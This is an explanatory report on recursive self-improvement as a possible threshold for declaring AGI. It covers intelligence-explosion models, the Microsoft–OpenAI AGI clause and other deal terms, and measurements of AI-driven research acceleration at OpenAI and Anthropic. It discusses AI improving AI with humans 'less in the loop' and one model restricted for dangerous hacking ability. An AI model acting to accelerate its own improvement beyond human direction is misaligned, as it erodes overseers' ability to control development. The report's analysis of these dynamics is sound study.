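# Recursive self-improvement as a threshold for declaring artificial general intelligence, and what a declaration changes in contracts and competition

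## What are recursive self-improvement and AGI, and why would a company declare either?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement increases the capacity to make the next one. People discussing AI often conflate this process with the level of ability that defines AGI, because a system that can do AI research well might soon help build successors that do everything else well.

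AGI has also been a term in commercial contracts. For several years OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had agreements with its largest investor, Microsoft, under which a formal declaration that OpenAI had built AGI could change what each company owed the other. Declaring AGI could therefore mean announcing it publicly or invoking a contract.

### What AGI means

The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

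Each part of that wording sets a condition. A system that needs a person to check every step is not highly autonomous. The system must also outperform people, not just match them. The comparison is based on paid work, so a program that proves theorems but cannot run an accounts department falls short. The word "most" is the least precise part, since it could refer to tasks, occupations, hours or wages. Nothing in the wording excludes manual labour, which a purely digital system cannot do. In the Charter, OpenAI did not specify a test or who would judge the result, and it did not mention self-improvement.

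There are other definitions of AGI, including some from OpenAI itself. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention autonomy or work. A company's claim that it has AGI, or nearly has it, means little unless we know which definition the company is using.

### Where the idea of recursive self-improvement comes from

Discussions of recursive self-improvement usually start with a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. Yudkowsky (2013) reprints its central passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence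 explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

Many people have since questioned Good's argument. A machine that designs better than its makers can improve on their work, but the argument does not establish how large each improvement is or how much effort the next one takes. If every generation is much harder to improve than the last, the process slows to a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the problem in terms of returns on reinvestment and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produced by splitting atoms. Such a reaction dies away if *k* is below one and sustains its own growth if *k* is above one.

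AI progress can be modeled in a similar way. Suppose that one unit of improvement makes possible *k* further units, which make possible *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is 0.5, progress levels off at a total of two units, double the original gain. If *k* stays at 1.1, progress never stops. Yudkowsky sketched three cases: a "fizzle" with *k* below one, a "combustion" with *k* slightly above one, in which AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy, and an explosion with *k* far above one. The time each round takes matters as much as *k*. The Chicago reactor had a *k* of only 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. If the neutrons released at the moment of fission had reached that *k* without the delayed ones, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So self-improvement could be recursive and still be slow, and announcing it would not by itself amount to announcing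 an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky also supplied the picture of recursive self-improvement that many people still have in mind. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and rationality, adds that such a program would probably start with minimal intelligence and improve itself over many rounds, without human help, until it reached or passed the human level.

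In Good's account, a machine already outdoes people at everything, and so is beyond AGI, before it starts improving itself. A seed AI improves itself first and becomes generally capable later, if at all, so a developer with a working seed AI might still be far short of AGI.

Either process is recursive only if it increases the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, credit Yudkowsky with this distinction. A translation program that adjusts its own settings and then translates better has improved itself, but the improvement is recursive only if the adjusted program is also better at finding adjustments.

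### A laboratory can be the thing that improves

AI progress today comes mainly from building new models, rather than from a program editing its own code. A large language model consists mostly of numerical weights, often many billions of them, which a training process sets. Neither people nor the model itself can improve it much by reading those weights and correcting them. Instead, people and AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with many steps) write training code, prepare data and run experiments on large clusters of computers to produce a successor. The new model then does some of the agents' work on the next one, so the loop involves the whole research organisation, including its people.

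The older theory allows for this. Yudkowsky chose the word "agency" over "agent" to include well-coordinated groups, and asked whether self-improvement could become self-sustaining in "a global population of AIs" as well as in a single AI.

This kind of mixed loop already exists. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that for years developers have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In a more recent example from the same report, Anthropic says its Claude model now leads 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude can do most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* forecasts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years,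 with human researchers working alongside it.

It is hard to tell what drives a mixed loop. A laboratory can speed up because its models have become better researchers, which is self-improvement, or because it bought more chips and hired more people, which is not. From outside, these look alike. Companies also disagree on the threshold. According to ABC News, some call any feedback from AI into model development recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that develops models fully autonomously. The industry met the looser standard years ago, but Anthropic, for one, has not met the stricter one.

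### Capability, claim and declaration

A capability is what a system can do, and a public claim is what a company says publicly about it. In a contract, a declaration is a formal statement that has consequences under the agreement.

Suppose that in January 2026 OpenAI's agents could already do most kinds of paid work better than people. Declaring AGI would not have changed what the agents could do, but its other effects would have depended on how OpenAI declared it. If Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly claimed at a conference that the company had built AGI, share prices might have moved and rivals might have changed their plans, but Microsoft's rights would have stayed the same. A declaration under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft could also have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) states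 that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration, and under the terms then in force the payments would end once the panel had verified it.

Any of the three can occur without the others. A company can keep a capability secret or claim one it lacks. A contract can also define AGI in its own way, even by profit.

A company has ordinary reasons to make a public claim, since it needs money, staff and customers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March 2026 that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improving them, which an investor could take as a promise. A company also has reasons to hold back, because such a claim invites alarm and regulation. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", it added that rapid recursive self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue.

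In 2019 OpenAI needed capital for computing power, and raised it partly by licensing what it called "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The resulting agreement had an AGI clause, which would change the two companies' rights once OpenAI declared AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements up to April 2026. Neither company was a neutral judge of whether AGI had arrived, because a declaration stood to return control of OpenAI's most valuable technology to OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

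### The companies and the terms of their deals

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory and now runs its business through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft has been its partner since 2019 and, by OpenAI's account, held roughly 27 percent of that corporation in October 2025. Amazon, which runs the cloud-computing business AWS, has paid the full amount of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI and holds about 5 percent of the company, according to *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft both also own stakes in Anthropic, which competes directly with OpenAI. Google builds its own Gemini models and trains them on chips it designs.

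Because of these ties, a declaration by one developer would affect companies that are at once its investors, suppliers and competitors. The effect on them would depend on a few commercial terms.

A licence is permission to use something that another party owns. Microsoft has one for OpenAI's models and products, and can build them into its own software. An exclusive licence bars the owner from granting the same rights to anyone else. Microsoft's was exclusive until April 2026, when the two companies made it non-exclusive, as OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Exclusivity can also cover where a product is sold. Under the October 2025 agreement, other businesses that wanted to connect their software to OpenAI's models generally had to go through Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

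Such a licence covers intellectual property, which includes both a model and the knowledge of how to make it. Someone with a model's weights and the code that runs it can use it at once, while someone with the methods can build the next one. The October 2025 agreement treated these assets separately. It defined "research IP" as the confidential methods used in development, including models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research. Apart from those models, research IP did not include architecture, weights or the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft's rights to research IP were to expire sooner than its rights to models and products. Research IP is the sensitive category for recursive self-improvement, because a system that speeds up AI research may be worth more to its owner if used internally than if sold.

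A revenue share is a fixed percentage of a company's revenue that it pays to a partner. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), so it would owe $2 billion on $10 billion of covered revenue, whether or not it made a profit. Since April 2026, the total has been capped at an amount the companies have not published.

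A funding milestone, such as the one in Amazon's investment in OpenAI, is an event that obliges an investor to hand over money it has promised. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reports from regulatory filings that Amazon was to pay $15 billion at first and could pay the other $35 billion whenever it chose. It would have to pay the rest if OpenAI went public or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred, after which Amazon would have five business days. The definition of that event is blacked out in the public filing. A milestone could in principle be a technical achievement, in which case a company's statement about its own systems would be worth billions of dollars to it within a week.

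### From self-improvement to a change in the market

Together, these ideas form an argument that is often made too quickly. In this argument, a developer's AI begins to improve AI, and the improvement becomes recursive. The developer declares this to be AGI. Contracts then release the developer from its obligations, and its rivals cannot catch up.

Any step in that chain can fail. AI can do much of the research without the gains compounding, if each advance is harder to find than the last or if chips are in short supply. A system that recursively improves at AI research might remain mediocre at much of the other work the Charter's definition covers, and a developer whose system did meet the definition might choose not to announce it. A declaration may not change what the contracts require. Under the April 2026 amendment, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of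 OpenAI's technology progress", so declaring AGI before then would not end them. A lead over rivals matters only if it lasts, and a competitor with similar models and as many chips might reach the same point a few months later.

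## When does AI's help with AI research become recursive self-improvement?

Under the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement, AI developers reached it years ago. For a declaration, it matters more when the loop of AI improving AI becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the laboratory hired no one else and bought no more chips.

METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* instead defines it as requiring full autonomy.

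A fully autonomous laboratory, with no human researchers, would still slow down if each discovery took much more work than the last, while a laboratory that still employed people could speed up. For this reason, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

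### The condition for a loop that sustains itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a "reproduction number" for AI research, which plays the same role as *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. The model covers the whole research system, including its people, computers and testing procedures, and its main equation is:

d*x*/d*t* = *r* · *f*(*x*) · *e*^Φ

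- *x* is research capability, measured by how cheaply the system can complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. If *x* rises by 0.1, the tasks cost about 10% less. *t* is time, so d*x*/d*t* is the speed of progress.
- *r* is the baseline pace of research, which depends on such things as staff, money and chips.
- *f*(*x*) is how productive direct research remains at capability *x*. It falls as researchers use up the easier discoveries.
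- Φ is the boost from AI's own help, and *e* is the usual base of exponential growth. The boost at any moment depends on the capability that the system had a time *τ* earlier, because a better method has to go into a new model before that model can do better research.

Three further quantities determine whether the loop sustains itself. The recursive gain, *a*, is the proportional rise in research productivity that one unit of *x* would bring if none of the benefit got lost on the way. The operational closure, *χ*, is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, so it lies between 0 and 1. The hardening rate, *σ*, is the proportional fall in the productivity of direct research per unit of *x*. Burtsev's reproduction number is

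*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Suppose that *a* is 3, *σ* is 2 and the laboratory uses half of the potential benefit, so *χ* is 0.5. If *x* rises by 0.1, AI's help raises research productivity by about 16% (*e*^0.15), but harder problems lower it by about 18% (*e*^−0.2). Research ends up about 5% less productive, and *R* is 0.75. If the laboratory instead used 80% of the potential benefit, the same step would make research about 4% more productive, and *R* would be 1.2.

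The stability boundary is at *R* = 1. To find it, Burtsev adds a small extra gain, *ξ*, to the expected path of progress and asks what becomes of it. With *v* for the current speed of progress,

d*ξ*/d*t* = −*vσξ*(*t*) + *vχaξ*(*t* − *τ*)

The first term is the drag from harder research, and the second is the help that arrives after the delay. The extra gain shrinks over time if *R* is below one and grows if *R* is above one. Because *v* multiplies both terms, a laboratory that doubles its spending may progress much faster without moving closer to the boundary, at least in this simple model. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

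The delay *τ* does not appear in *R* either, but it limits how fast a self-sustaining loop can run. However fast the research goes, the extra gain grows at a rate of at most ln *R*/*τ*, so it multiplies by at most *R* in each round.

The process can also end because research gets harder. Burtsev assumes that each approach to AI has a limit, *X*, and that *σ* = *β*/(*X* − *x*), where *β* sets how steeply research gets harder. With *X* = 1 and *β* = 2, *σ* is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 four-fifths of the way there. Unless *χa* rises as steeply, *R* falls back below one. A new architecture could then raise the limit and start another burst.

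### A first gain of 10%

To see the effect of the boundary, suppose that AI raises a laboratory's research capacity by 10%, and that each gain leads to another *ρ* times as large. When research is fast compared with the delay, *ρ* equals Burtsev's *R*.

With *ρ* = 0.7, the gains are 10 percentage points of the original capacity, then 7, then 4.9, and so on. Their sum approaches 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 33 points, so the laboratory ends up about a third more productive. With *ρ* = 1.2, the first five gains are 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 points, which add up to about 74, and each further gain is larger than the one before.

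Five rounds take 15 months if each lasts three months, and five years if each lasts a year. The table shows the total gain in percentage points, assuming each round's gain arrives at the end of that round.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ρ* = 0.7, three-month rounds | 25 | 31 | 33 |
| *ρ* = 1.2, twelve-month rounds | 10 | 22 | 36 |
| *ρ* = 1.2, three-month rounds | 54 | 165 | 396 |

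For two years, the slow loop is behind the fast one, even though the slow loop will keep growing and the fast one is dying out. An observer comparing the two laboratories during that time would probably mistake the fast loop for the self-sustaining one.

### Returns to software research

Economists draw a similar boundary by asking whether doubling the research that goes into AI software more than doubles the software's efficiency. Software is more efficient when it needs less computing power to reach the same level of performance. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies this test to a future in which AI can do all the work of AI researchers and the stock of chips stays fixed.

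In that future, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, twice the researchers finish the next doubling in three-quarters of the time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months. The return to research is the percentage rise in efficiency that eventually follows from a 1% rise in research input. It is above one in the first case and below one in the second.

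Forethought estimated that the efficiency of language models had been doubling about every six months. That figure drew partly on an estimate of eight months for training efficiency, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The report concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, which would put the return on that effort above one.

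Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power as a research input and estimate a return of about one. They assume that efficiency tripled each year, and that staff and computing power for experiments each roughly tripled too. They cite other estimates of efficiency growth, ranging from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs still tripled each year, those figures would imply returns of about 0.8 and 2.1, so the evidence doesn't show whether the return is above or below one.

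In today's laboratories, where AI does only part of the work, better software makes research more productive by making models more capable, rather than simply by adding researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. For that doubling to lead to another, each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

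They put the actual figure at no more than about 9% a point, spreading a fourfold productivity gain, reported by Anthropic's engineers, over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research productivity by almost 50%. With a return of one, efficiency then also rises by almost 50%, well short of another doubling. In the terms of the worked example, *ρ* is about 0.56.

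That result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year and the return is 2.1, the same 9% gives a *ρ* of about 1.2, above the boundary. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, *ρ* would be about 0.6 even with the higher return. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the engineers' survey dates from April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each additional point has been rising, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

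The estimated return comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, and AI agents may run out of ideas sooner than people do. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements early, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at around $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' result came from a single run in mid-2026, so it shows how such a loop can stall but doesn't establish how far current agents can go.

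### Computing power for experiments

An idea for training a better model is of little use until someone tests it, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and that the rest went to experiments. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

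How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below one, the scarce input limits output. In a standard formula that weights researchers and chips equally, multiplying the researchers by 100 while the chips stay the same raises research output about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is 0.5, output less than doubles, no matter how many researchers are added.

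Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula, but the results were inconclusive, as they acknowledge in their paper with Cunningham. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. A fixed stock of chips can support more tests as software improves if small tests reliably predict what will happen in a large model, but the number of useful tests may not rise at all if the tests have to be large.

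Forethought answers the objection by arguing that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments over time. This helps less if the best improvements work only at large scale. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a model in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by either algorithm quality or computing power, whichever is smaller. With computing power at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further has no effect until the laboratory gets more chips.

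Some evidence supports a weaker version of that pattern. One study they cite found efficiency improving 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. But laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. Researchers short of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that do more with small training runs.

A successful developer's stock of chips will grow, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more. This makes acceleration more likely, but the loop then depends partly on building data centres and expanding the power supply, which takes much longer than improving software. The computing objection is therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden explosion driven by software alone, but a weaker reason to doubt a slower acceleration in which the stock of chips also grows.

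### The slowest task

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can help with 90 days of the work. If AI makes that work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes ten days, because people have to do the rest. The remaining work might be choosing which problem to pursue or judging an ambiguous result.

The same thing can happen inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process while another stays the same. If each part accounts for half the computing cost, making one ten times cheaper cuts the total by 45%, but making it ten times cheaper again saves only another 4.5% of the original cost. Some parts can also improve only so far. If low-level chip routines already run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, their efficiency can at most double.

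Such a bottleneck lasts only as long as AI can't do the task. If AI in the 100-day project learned to do half of what people still did, the minimum would fall from ten days to five. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes this argument for growth in general. It says AI would have to automate 13% of tasks for fully explosive growth, but only under an assumption that rules out bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, adding AI workers has less and less effect unless new tasks are automated fast enough to compensate.

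So even a very high level of automation is not enough to predict whether progress will accelerate. That also depends on how long the remaining human work takes and how fast that time is shrinking. A laboratory that has automated 95% of its research and is stuck there could be further from a self-sustaining loop than one that has automated 70% and is adding several percentage points every month.

### Slow training runs

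Training a large model can take months, and the new model cannot help with research until training is done. But Forethought argues that more efficient software can also shorten training, so each new model could take less time to produce than the last.

The doublings cannot keep getting faster forever. In the earlier example, they took 12 months, then 9, then less than 7, each three-quarters as long as the one before. The whole infinite series adds up to 48 months, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite within four years. But the thirtieth doubling would have to take about two hours, including the time to design, train and test the new system.

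Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that growth in discrete rounds can reach infinity in finite time only if the length of each round, which it calls the "generation time", shrinks towards zero fast enough. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would meet this condition, but rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, capability cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large each improvement is.

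This rules out very little that matters in practice. If each round takes at least six months but doubles capability, capability can still grow fourfold a year. The paper also points out that a constant tenfold speed-up of human research would produce a decade of progress every year. Slow training runs limit how fast a self-sustaining loop can go, as *τ* does in Burtsev's model, but they do not prevent one from starting.

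### Does the system need a description of itself?

None of these models accounts for how an AI system is built. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed that gains cannot keep compounding without human help unless the system's structure includes a form of self-reference, meaning that the system can examine and simulate a working description of itself.

They started from a puzzle that the mathematician John von Neumann studied in the 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things produce offspring as complex as they are, and sometimes more so. Von Neumann's solution was a machine that carries its own blueprint. One part reads the blueprint and builds a new machine, and another copies the blueprint without interpreting it. A controller then puts the copy into the new machine, which can repeat the process.

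Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that a computer program can behave as if it had access to its own code. For any procedure *f* that turns one program into another and always finishes, some program *e* behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. Zhang and colleagues chose a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and rewrites the program accordingly. The theorem then guarantees that some program does all this to itself.

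They also proved a result in the other direction, that any finite, self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must include a description of itself and a means of reading it. From this they conjectured an "introspection threshold" for sustained self-improvement. They found no evidence that current language models have crossed it, since there is no sign that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights. They also noted that when models criticise and revise their own answers, the answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and often get worse without outside feedback.

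The proof does not apply to an AI laboratory, because a laboratory is not a self-contained program. It keeps its weights, training code and experimental records in files that engineers and AI agents can open, and it tests each new model against outside benchmarks. If a description is necessary, the laboratory already has one in those files, even though no model contains it.

Compounding does not require complete self-modification either. For centuries, scientists have used instruments to build better instruments without a description of their own brains. Self-reference would not be enough for compounding, because, as Zhang and colleagues say, their theorems do not guarantee that performance improves. A program that can rewrite all of its code could still have an *R* far below one.

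The argument is more useful for explaining why a model working alone tends to stall. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement, so a system has to test its changes. Testing takes time and chips, and a model that cannot judge its own work will waste much of what it produces. In Burtsev's terms, poor self-evaluation lowers *χ* and lengthens *τ*. A laboratory can compensate with good outside tests.

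### What a company would be declaring

A company that declared its AI self-improving in the strict sense would be making a claim about its whole research operation. In the first numerical example, *R* rose from 0.75 to 1.2 without any change in the model's abilities, because the laboratory used 80% of the potential benefit instead of 50%. Faster code review or better testing might be enough to achieve that.

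Several companies may cross the boundary together even if none would cross it alone. Suppose that two laboratories each turn a gain into a further gain 0.7 times as large, and that each also gives the other a gain 0.4 times as large through publications, shared tools and staff moves. Neither laboratory's loop would sustain itself alone, but the combined loop would, because its reproduction number is 1.1. Burtsev proves the general result, which also matters for how long a leading developer could keep its advantage.

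The company might not know when it had crossed the boundary. Just above it, the extra gains grow so slowly that they look like ordinary progress, and new chips could equally explain a few good quarters. Forethought adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how returns will change later. The most convincing evidence would come from measuring how much each of several successive generations of models helped to produce the next, but the company would have crossed the boundary before those measurements were complete.

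Crossing the boundary also would not mean that the company had reached AGI. Burtsev places AGI halfway to the limit of the current approach and simulates several futures, with numbers chosen for illustration. In one, *R* starts at 0.75, peaks at just under 1.1 and is back at about 0.75 when the system reaches AGI, so the self-sustaining period starts and ends before AGI. In another, AI's help is much weaker and *R* never exceeds 0.2, but the system still reaches AGI, nearly three years sooner than it would without AI's help.

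## How close are developers, by their own measures?

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure how much of their research is done by AI and how much this speeds it up. Their figures rose steeply during 2026. METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. None of the published figures show whether the acceleration would continue if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing.

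### OpenAI's research agents

In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The evidence came from records of how OpenAI's research staff used coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose outcome could be established. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty, but people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

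In a second *Research acceleration* post, subtitled "The jagged frontier" (November 18, 2026), OpenAI reported that in October agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs trained models.

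A month after OpenAI said it had an automated intern, its agents completed fewer than half of their half-day tasks without human help. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because its definition of an intern allows for human direction.

The 46% covers only the tasks that staff chose to hand over. If they mostly pick tasks they expect an agent to manage, the rate for all research tasks of that length would be lower. Their choices could also hide some of the agents' improvement, because OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

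### What a 46% success rate saves

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in total. Suppose also that a person needs 15 minutes to check each attempt and has to do any failed task from scratch. The table shows how many hours of human work remain at each of OpenAI's success rates.

| Success rate | Hours of human work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (all tasks, March) | 256 | 1.2 times |
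| 46% (all tasks, October) | 187 | 1.6 times |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 88 | 3.4 times |
| 25% (code that runs models) | 250 | 1.2 times |

Doubling the success rate therefore saves a useful amount of time but doesn't double anyone's output. A project with 100 monitoring tasks and 100 coding tasks of this kind would take 338 hours instead of 600, making it 1.8 times as fast. Perfect monitoring agents would raise the speedup only to 2.2 times, because most of the remaining work would be coding.

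OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more and more of its researchers' time. In September, high-level planning still made up very little of its agents' output, and people set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

OpenAI's other measures mostly count effort. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less total time than the staff worked. An agent that spends all day on the wrong approach still adds a full day to this count. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use of agents came to over $600 a day in August and $2,400 a day in the November post, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest users ran up $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI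 would be unlikely to allow this spending if it thought the agents were useless, but the amount is a poor guide to how much they speed up research.

The number of experiments per researcher running them also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had acquired many more chips since 2025, which would also have raised that number. Chips still seem to have been in short supply that month. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59%. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, because they moved other models onto the free chips quickly enough to offset about 85% of the drop.

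### Eight times as much code

By Anthropic's best-known measure, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude had written much of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what the figure could mean for a researcher's total output. The answer again depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between code and the rest of the researcher's work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding.

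- With an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of everything else. Researchers would produce eight times as much only if coding had become about 23 times faster. They would then spend about 17% of their time on it, and their total output would be 2.7 times what it was.
- With an elasticity of 2, extra code can replace much of the other work, so researchers would spend more time coding. A fivefold speed-up would be enough to explain the eightfold rise, and total output would be 2.9 times what it was.

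The total hardly changes between the two cases, so METR could conclude that the gain was plausibly more than twofold without knowing the elasticity. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much in 2026 as it was in 2024. If Claude writes longer programs for the same purpose, or if engineers now write code they would once have considered too minor to bother with, the gain is smaller than calculated.

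Google has published fewer comparable figures. Its parent company, Alphabet, said in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. An older result from Google DeepMind is more informative because it shows how an improvement affected the next model's training. In May 2025, the company announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini, had made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AI had improved the production of AI, but the overall gain was much smaller than 23% because the routine was a small part of training.

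### METR's study of Anthropic

METR, an outside group, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

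METR measured Anthropic's progress on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. This judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and much of a researcher's work is not well specified.

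METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers.

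Some of the strongest public evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding recent internal models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. This matters because a self-sustaining loop should produce continuing acceleration rather than a single jump.

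The finding surprised some close observers. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Tests of public models are consistent with METR's study, although *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities being tested are getting harder to measure.

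### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

The large developers have policies that name levels of AI ability that call for stronger precautions, and some of these levels concern AI research. A company's statement that it has reached one of these levels is more formal than an executive's remark at a conference. But the company writes the test, judges the result and decides most of the consequences.

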